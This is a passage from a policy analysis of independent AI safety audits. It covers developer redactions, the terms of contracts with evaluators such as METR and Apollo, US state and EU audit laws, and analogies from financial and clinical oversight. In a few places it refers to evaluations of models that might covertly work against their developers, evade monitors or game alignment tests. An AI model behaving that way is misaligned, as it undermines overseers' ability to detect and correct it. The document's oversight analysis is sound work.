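On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan recounts that both still wanted strict control on 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei's essay. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. One measure under discussion was to have the companies' employees watch embedded teams work. An observer could make other staff less candid, which would keep some findings out of even the first draft.

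Stan summarises the different answers the companies gave Reuters. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve a new evaluator's reports until that evaluator is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire texts. It said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers about any large cuts.

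Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story. The company keeps, at least over new evaluators, the kind of control that Amodei had said evaluators should be free of. Its reason is not very convincing, because although a new evaluator will probably misread some results, Anthropic could correct those mistakes with comments and, if the evaluator wouldn't listen, with a published reply. New evaluators are also in the weakest position to dispute wording with the company. If Accenture's Faculty unit counts as new, Anthropic can block reports from the first embedded evaluator it announced.

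Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's conclusions. EconoTimes noted that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's older, less favourable agreement with Anthropic let the company veto an entire review. That agreement covered the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published on 20 October, because they had started work before the announcement. Anthropic had by then worked with METR on several reviews, so its answer to Reuters did not describe this contract, though it may have described the newer terms or how Anthropic behaved in practice. Jurkovic and colleagues made only small changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

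OpenAI's answer is consistent with the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI made cuts and METR and Redwood marked them, but not with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 a year earlier. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, or it may ask for different powers in different contracts.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems, copies of models saved during training, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

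Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing well. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides agreed on.

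Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has far more money at stake than a fee, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

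Apollo says it will publish two reports, one on what OpenAI's training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. As written, these terms are quite good for a confidentiality review, but the word "request" leaves open what happens if Apollo refuses.

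Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team switched off a monitor for a month. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it, subject to redactions. Without access to the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

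OpenAI's rule has a reasonable purpose, which is to keep gossip out of safety reports. People exaggerate in casual conversation, and engineers get things wrong about other teams. But an auditor could deal with gossip by labelling it as one employee's account. The rule instead gives OpenAI a say over the type of evidence most likely to contradict its official version. The right to disclose a refusal partly makes up for this, since readers would wonder why OpenAI would not confirm a claim about its monitors.

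Most of the public criticism concerned access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

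Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He reads this as a retreat, though he hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards something better.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. This is a fair answer for a four-month pilot, but the limits on access make the attestation rule more restrictive than it looks. An assessor that could read Slack might confirm the engineer's story about the monitor without OpenAI's help.

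### Trade secrets

Reuters' sources described a fear that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Editorial control over reports does little to prevent this, because an employee can tell a competitor about a training method without publishing it. Confidentiality rules within the evaluator suit this risk better. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about its work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules mainly guard against careless leaks, but they also limit how much a disloyal employee could reveal.

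An audit report could also reveal confidential information, and this risk gives developers a stronger case for reviewing the text. Once a training method is published, every competitor can read it and the developer can't take it back. Anthropic lists information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes what developers want from outside assessors. Assessors can confirm a developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. They should complement rather than replace the company's internal teams, who know the systems best. The Forum also says full openness is difficult because an assessor may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat a test properly, and some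 of these could reveal sensitive techniques or intellectual property.

Secrecy can also serve safety. If publishing the evidence that Anthropic removed in November would have sped up its rivals, anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should count publication as a harm. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's lead, so they also serve its own interests.

Developers can also argue that secrecy makes them more willing to open their records, and METR's experience offers some support. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic cut nothing from the review. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive internal data, and Anthropic made large cuts to the resulting report. The two projects differed in other ways, but a redacted report based on a developer's records may well be more useful than a complete report written without access to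 them.

The facts a developer wants to keep secret are often also the evidence of risk. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if a developer found a way to train models with much less human supervision, its rivals would want to know how the method works. An outside expert would need the same information to judge whether the resulting models might have picked up habits that nobody checked for.

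Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. An evaluator that has studied the training data may be able to tell, but if it can publish only its conclusion, other researchers can't check its reasoning or use it to build a better test. The Forum itself describes a useful kind of review in which assessors trace a safety argument from the evidence to the conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Readers can't review an auditor's reasoning this way if the audit is heavily redacted.

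The developer also decides what counts as a secret, and it loses very little by claiming too much. On balance, trade secrets justify removing some evidence from a report, but hardly ever a conclusion. They are also a reason to let a second evaluator read what the public can't.

### Clauses that would protect both sides

A contract can protect a developer's secrets without giving the developer control over the auditor's conclusions. The table lists six clauses that would largely achieve this. Many contracts are private, so the table reflects only terms that companies and evaluators have disclosed.

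| Clause | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The contract lists the secrets that the developer may remove | Proposed. METR's terms at Anthropic cover all non-public information, and Apollo's at OpenAI cover confidential information |
| The developer has a fixed period for its review | Proposed |
| The auditor may tell readers about redactions | In use by METR at Anthropic and by Apollo at OpenAI |
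| The auditor may say that a cut affects its conclusions | In use by METR at Anthropic and by Apollo at OpenAI |
| A neutral referee settles disputes over cuts | Proposed |
| The developer may not end the work because of adverse findings | Proposed |

A usable list of secrets that a developer may remove might include attack instructions, training methods, customers' data and exact figures for computing power. It should also state what the developer may never remove, above all that a risk exists and how serious it is. Apollo's terms rule out cutting a finding only because it is unfavourable, but a developer can nearly always think of another reason. It is much easier to check whether a paragraph describes a training method than why the developer wanted it removed.

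The list should also cover the evaluator's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection. If a developer gets an evaluator's private test questions, it can train its model on them and make the test worthless.

Even a strict list would allow large cuts when the evidence concerns training or computing power. The contract could therefore require the developer to offer the closest substitute that protects the secret, such as a range in place of an exact figure. OpenAI accepted something similar in the Hugging Face report when METR and Redwood paraphrased some quotations it would not allow. Redactions could also expire. A training method valuable today may be common knowledge in 18 months, while the evidence could still be useful to researchers.

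A time limit prevents a developer from stalling until a finding no longer matters. OpenAI finished its review of the Hugging Face report in about three weeks, but a less cooperative company could take three months. The open letter on embedded evaluators calls for a limit but doesn't specify a number. If the limit were 15 working days, for example, an auditor who had received no reply could publish on the sixteenth. Security flaws that the developer is still fixing would need a longer period with its own deadline. Before a model's release, even 15 days may be too long, so the auditor might also have the right to publish a one-page summary of its conclusions within three days.

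METR has done the most to show readers what is missing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a statement about redactions for all four companies, similar to the one in the Hugging Face report. In March, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, with an appendix explaining how they differ. The November assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR also admits that some cuts are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to hide.

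A developer that can redact an audit report might also redact any mention of its redactions. To prevent this, the auditor and developer could agree on a few standard sentences before the work starts. For example, "The developer removed evidence that we consider important to this conclusion" reveals no secrets, and the auditor could add it to any section without asking. A milder version could state that the missing evidence was useful but not essential. The developer would have no say over which sentence the auditor used.

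A referee would handle the disputes that remain. The referee could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, or a specialist whom both sides accept, and would work under the same secrecy rules as the auditor. To keep the process short, each side could submit its preferred wording and the referee would have to choose one, which discourages extreme demands. But the same referee would probably hear the developer's disputes with many auditors, and a referee who wants more cases may favour the developer. The parties could reduce this bias by drawing the referee at random from an agreed panel.

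The ban on ending the work because of adverse findings is the hardest clause to enforce, since a developer can always say it stopped for budget reasons. A guaranteed term works better because nobody has to prove a motive and the auditor has less to lose by publishing, as in the earlier worked example. For an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees, the guarantee would have to cover access, with named systems and a deadline for answering requests. Otherwise a developer unhappy with a report could let the evaluation continue but take a month to send each file.

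## Laws and promises that require publication

Even a contract with all six of those clauses permits publication but doesn't require it. Without a duty to publish, the auditor and the developer can still agree to withhold a bad result, and nobody outside would know.

### How a duty changes the auditor's choice

If a law requires every large developer to publish an audit report by 1 March, anyone can see on 2 March which companies have not. In the earlier worked example, staying silent cost the auditor an expected $2 million and publishing cost $4 million. If someone notices a missing report nine times out of ten, the expected cost of silence rises to $18 million, so the auditor is much better off publishing.

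The duty to publish probably also makes an auditor less likely to lose a client over an adverse finding. An auditor that volunteers such a finding has chosen to embarrass its client. If the law requires publication, any competitor would have had to publish it too, so the developer gains less by replacing the auditor.

A deadline does little to control wording, though. In the same example, a softened report cost the auditor only $1.4 million and would still meet the deadline. A bare duty to publish would therefore lead some auditors who would have stayed silent to publish vague reports, unless the rules also specify what a report must contain.

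A law can require publication of the full report, a summary, or only the fact that an audit took place. For the faulty network safeguards, the full report would state that the attack worked in 46 of 50 attempts, even if the developer had removed the description of the attack method. A summary might mention "weaknesses in some safeguards". A bare notice would state only that a named auditor tested the safeguards in March, which reveals no secrets but lets a customer or journalist ask what the auditor found.

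It also matters who has to publish. If the duty falls on the developer, the state can fine a company with billions in revenue, and the auditor doesn't have to defy its client. But a developer that publishes the summary also gets to write it, and HireVue's press release showed the risk in that. If the duty falls on the auditor, the auditor controls the wording, and its client can't easily enforce a contract that forbids what the law requires. However, a small auditor may be so afraid of accidentally revealing a trade secret that it cuts more than it needs to.

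### What the laws require in December 2026

No US state law now in force makes a frontier developer hire an outside auditor or publish an auditor's report. The table shows the main rules that come closest.

| Rule | Status | Outside assessment | What the public gets | Who sees the uncut text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Optional | The developer's summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | The developer, which must keep it for five years |
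| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional | The same | The same |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audit | The developer's summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | The auditor and the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | A summary of the developer's own report, where necessary | The EU's AI Office |

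**California.** SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. When such a company releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It could disclose only that two outside organisations tested the model's hacking abilities, unless those tests were part of the assessments under its own safety framework. In that case, it would also have to summarise the results, but it would not have to name the evaluators or publish their reports.

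The definition of catastrophic risk limits the duty further. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator's finding that a model helps burglars or leaks its users' medical records would normally not meet this definition.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover some selective reporting. If a developer summarised three reassuring outside tests and omitted a fourth that contradicted them, the state could argue that the summary was misleading. But the state would first have to learn about the fourth test, perhaps from an employee whom the act protects as a whistleblower.

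SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law does not assign anyone to compare the published text with the original, so usually only the developer judges whether a redaction is justified.

In 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly added annual outside audits to SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 so that the audit industry could grow. The enacted law omits them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer see SB 53 more favourably, as a first step that produces evidence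 for later policy, though they too think California needs stronger arrangements for assessing models. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rules on outside evaluators and redactions almost word for word. Violations, which include failing to publish a required document, carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

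New York also considered mandatory audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an annual audit with a published, redacted summary report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment dropped the audit, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates its removal to an earlier stage of the bill. Either way, the law that takes effect in January does not require an audit.

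**Illinois.** In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

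The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the act, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method and list conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Readers can therefore compare the developer's summary with the auditor's text, which should discourage the worst distortions.

The act has some weaknesses. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework, but not whether the model is safe. If the framework doesn't mention attacks that split a request into pieces, the developer could pass even if its safeguards fail against them. The act also sets no deadline for the auditor, and the 30 days start only when the developer receives the report. A developer unhappy with a draft could delay the report by continuing to ask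 questions about it.

Illinois does not routinely check the redactions either. The developer sends the state the redacted copy, and even if officials ask to see the report, the developer only has to show it "with redactions". But the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

In July a committee of the New York State Assembly (2026) introduced a bill that would fix much of this. The auditor, which the bill calls a verifier, would publish its own summary within 60 days of completing the report, and the developer would have to link to it. The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. The state could inspect the unredacted report, and the regulator would decide what a report must contain and what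 a summary may leave out. The developer would still choose and pay the verifier but would have much less control over what readers see.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, which create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Only registered auditors may conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the bills. Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend a licensing system. Like Connecticut's certification pilot, these measures mainly concern who may audit. OpenAI has also endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would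 require independent audits of AI models*, but an audit requirement does not inform the public unless the findings must be published.

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety and security duties. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the act. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

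Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer may skip this if the model is comparably safe to a proven one, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer could abuse the second exception by offering terms that no self-respecting evaluator would accept and then reporting that it had found nobody.

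Under the Code, the AI Office gets the developer's full report on the model, along with any available reports from external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The public gets only a summary of the developer's report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office can therefore check what was removed, which no official routinely does under the state laws. But a strict nondisclosure agreement might prevent the AI Office from receiving an evaluator's report unless it uses its legal powers to demand it.

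The AI Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, so outsiders can tell when one is missing. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in the week that enforcement began and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Nobody could make a similar count of missing external evaluations, because a developer can invoke an exception without telling the public.

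### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has required published audits in a different industry for a few years. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, along with an account of what it did about the recommendations.

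Platforms may remove confidential information from the published version, but they must send the complete version to the Commission and a national regulator and explain the cuts. The Commission can then compare the two versions, and it has the power to fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Many of the first audit reports, which platforms published on their own websites in late 2024, included negative conclusions about particular obligations. The platforms had chosen and paid the auditors, so these reports are decent evidence that a legal duty can get adverse findings published even under that arrangement. However, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with one faulty form can get the same overall verdict as a platform with a dangerous recommendation system.

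The content of the reports drew more criticism. In *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel faulted auditors for relying too much on the platforms' own interpretations of the law. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since an auditor doesn't want to contradict a regulator, but readers often most wanted to know about those obligations. An auditor of a frontier model could similarly decline to judge its safeguards because the developer was still investigating an incident.

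Auditors of AI safety would also have less to measure against. An auditor can check whether a platform gives users a way to appeal against a deleted post, but must use judgment to decide whether a developer has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of a model. The auditor can easily adopt the developer's definition of "adequately".

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a duty to publish can fail. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary gives selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for later ones.

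For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the software's score as one consideration among several, in which case it doesn't need an audit. It doesn't have to disclose or explain this decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an employer with no posted audit may have broken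 the law, been exempt or used no such tool.

The loophole may also have skewed the published audits toward good results. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, where the ratio is one group's rate divided by that of the most successful group, and 0.8 is a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, since a published ratio of 0.6 would help anyone who wanted to sue it.

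The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, published a review of how the city's consumer department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints, although rejected candidates rarely know that software played a part. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

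A simple fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to post a statement that either links to its audit or declares that it uses no covered tool and explains why. A false declaration would then be an offence, and it would be obvious if an employer had posted nothing. AI laws could similarly require developers to state publicly, on the day they release a model, if they used no outside evaluator or relied on an exception in the EU Code.

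### Promising to publish before knowing the result

Without waiting for a law, a developer can announce an audit before it starts, promise to publish the report whatever the outcome, and set a date. The promise is valuable because it is made before the developer or the auditor knows whether the report will be flattering, when both can readily agree to publish it. By the end of the audit, they may know that it will be embarrassing, and a developer that has promised nothing can simply withhold the report.

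OpenAI's November announcement partly did this by naming four assessors at the start. People now know that Apollo Research owes the public two reports, so they will ask if the reports don't appear. The six companies that must engage auditors by 31 December could easily do the same by announcing the auditor's name, the models and risks it will examine, and the date its report is due.

Such promises are easy to evade when the deadline is vague. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and it had described the early release as experimental. A company that promises to publish "at release" can argue that an experimental release doesn't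 count. A promise to publish within 15 days of giving anyone outside the company access would rule out that argument.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they write, so they can also make a promise legally binding by including it in their framework. If a large developer promised in its framework to publish every outside assessment of catastrophic risk within 30 days, failing to do so would break the law. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification for it. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company never to include the promise.

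### What clinical trials did about missing results

Medicine also had a problem with unfavorable results going unpublished, and its main response was to require that trials be registered in advance. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. Since 2007, US law has also required most drug trials to be registered and their results to be published on a government website, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date.

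A register entry records what researchers plan to measure, so readers can spot trials that were never published and trials that replaced their main outcome with a better-looking one. Kaplan and Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), studied large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard for these trials, only 2 did. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because treatments had also improved, which makes a further benefit harder to show.

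Registration has not made everyone publish. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. The study was possible only because the register listed which results were due, and critics could then name the sponsors that had not reported.

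A register of AI audits could list the auditor, the developer, the exact version of the model, the risks in scope, the planned tests, the agreed access, and the start and report dates. The auditor would file the entry before its first test. If the developer later narrowed the scope, the entry would show both the original scope and the narrower one. For the network safeguards, readers would learn that the auditor had planned to test them in March and that someone had dropped the test in April.

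Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors. The register could keep such an entry sealed until the model's release, or for six months if the developer never released it. Similarly, entries for new medical devices in the American trial register can already stay hidden until the regulator approves the device.

The comparison with drug trials is weaker when it comes to planning. A drug trial tests one hypothesis, but a good evaluator explores a model and follows up on whatever looks strange. The evaluator could register its questions and minimum tests in advance, then label everything else in the report as unplanned. Otherwise, an auditor might hesitate to pursue a surprising lead because it wasn't registered.

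AI also has no equivalent of the medical journals, which could make registration compulsory in practice by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Large customers, insurers and government buyers might do the same for AI audits by refusing to rely on any that the auditor had not registered beforehand. A developer hoping to win a contract with a favourable report would then need its audits registered before it knew which reports would be favourable.

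### Narrower audits and blander reports

Compulsory publication could make audits worse. A developer that expects the report to be published will want a narrow scope, and may show the auditor only what the law requires. The auditor, expecting journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to read the report closely, may write "opportunities for improvement exist" and give the client the real criticism by phone. On this view, a candid private report that gets a flaw fixed does more good than a public report too vague to learn from.

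Local Law 144 and the first Digital Services Act audits support the worry about scope, because audits under both laws did not cover some awkward matters. The worry about tone is harder to test, and METR's Hugging Face report shows that tone can change even without a legal duty to publish.

Rules about content can limit both problems. The law or the regulator can set a minimum scope and require an auditor that leaves out part of it to state who decided that. The EU's three possible opinions make it hard for an auditor to avoid a verdict altogether. Requiring figures helps even more, because "46 of 50 attempts" is much harder to soften than an adjective. However, auditors may end up checking only the items on a fixed list and miss new dangers outside it, so a fixed minimum should leave them time and access to look further.

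A regulator that reads the full version can also discourage vague writing. If the auditor told the client privately that the safeguards had collapsed but told the public that they "could be strengthened", an official with both texts would notice. This works only if the duty covers everything the auditor gave the client in writing, including slides and letters, and even then it would not cover advice given by telephone.

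American accounting law offers a way to keep some of the benefits of private criticism. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board finds weaknesses in an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps those criticisms private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the weaknesses to the board's satisfaction. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them and lets inspectors write frankly. A similar delay might suit a developer's internal failings, such as a security team that skips its checks. It would be a poor fit for flaws in a released model, because customers would go on relying on faulty safeguards for up to a year, which is a long time in AI. For those flaws, the delay should last only as long as a repair reasonably takes.

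## Duties to warn an authority or explain a resignation

Suppose an auditor discovers that a released model will help a stranger attack a power grid. The auditor has good reason to delay publishing the finding until the developer fixes the flaw, but if it tells only the developer, nobody else can make sure that the developer acts. The auditor could also warn a public authority in confidence, and the authority could press for a repair or, if it has the legal power, restrict the model.

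### The procedure for financial auditors

Financial auditors in the United States already have a duty like this. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies when the auditor of a company that files accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) comes across signs of an illegal act. The U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* sets out the steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. It tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
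2. The auditor reports directly to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects this failure to make it resign or depart from its standard report.
3. The company has one business day after the board receives that report to notify the SEC, and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. It may resign, but it still has to send the report.

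If the board receives the report on a Monday, the SEC should therefore know by Wednesday. Management gets the first chance to fix the problem, and if it does, the company doesn't have to involve the SEC. Private parties can't sue the auditor over anything in a report it sends to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. The auditor can also truthfully tell an angry client that the law required it to report.

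The White House accord, as reported, stops at the second step, so if the board does nothing, the AI auditor has no one else to report to.

### Five reports a year

Companies and auditors have rarely had to use the last two steps, or have rarely admitted having to. *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted six reports to the SEC by mid-December 1999. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 by May 2003. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years. The SEC let its official approval to collect the reports expire in 2021 because it doesn't need approval to collect fewer than ten a year.

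By comparison, the SEC's enforcement division told GAO that it had processed about 600 cases in its last fiscal year, and that nearly 140 of them (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. The comparison is rough, since auditors probably never noticed the problem in many of those cases.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, told GAO that it expected few reports because managers or directors usually act once an auditor raises a problem. SEC officials agreed that this was one reason, but said auditors also sometimes decide that no report is required. The AICPA disputed this. In 2025 the SEC attributed the low number of reports to the high threshold for reporting.

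If the AICPA is right, the duty works mostly as a threat, and the SEC believes it gives auditors extra leverage over management. But an auditor that wants to keep its client can avoid the duty by judging that an illegal act was not material. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, a large number given that it had received only 29 reports. Six of the actions had ended in settlements, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years.

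The figures can't settle the argument, because nobody has published how often auditors warned managers at the first step and got the problem fixed. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring each auditor to tell the authority every year how many such warnings it gave.

The reports that did reach the SEC were often serious. Of the 29 companies involved, the SEC had taken action against eight and was still investigating ten. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had corrected the problem. The SEC keeps the reports confidential, so investors don't see them.

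### When an auditor leaves

An auditor can also resign or be dismissed before a dispute gets that far. In the United States, a listed company must announce any change of auditor within four business days, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. The law firm Perkins Coie says the company must disclose whether the auditor resigned, was fired or declined to continue, and any disagreements in the past two years. It must also disclose whether the auditor gave an adverse opinion, or no opinion, in that time. GAO adds that the company must disclose if the auditor no longer trusted what management told it, or wanted to widen the audit but could not.

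The company writes this announcement, so it must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the reasons given. If the auditor declines, SEC staff say the company should disclose that. Officials also read the announcements for signs that someone should have filed a Section 10A report.

In Britain, the *Companies Act 2006* requires an auditor that leaves a listed company, bank or insurer, for any reason, to send the company a statement of its reasons and a copy to the audit regulator at the same time. The company then has 14 days to circulate the statement to its shareholders and others entitled to see its accounts, or to ask a court to stop it. The court can do so only if the auditor is seeking "needless publicity for defamatory matter". Unless the court stops circulation, the auditor must also file the statement with the companies registrar. Failing to make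 the statement is a criminal offence.

An auditor's resignation from one of these companies has no effect until the auditor supplies the statement. The auditor can also require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, auditors previously had to make a statement only if they thought there was something relevant to report. The act required every departing auditor to make one, even if only to confirm that there was nothing to report, until Parliament relaxed this for some unlisted companies in 2015. A statement is easier to write when everyone must make one, because making it does not imply an accusation. But it can still be bland, and the accountancy body ICAEW has published advice called *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements*, which suggests that many of these statements are not informative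 enough.

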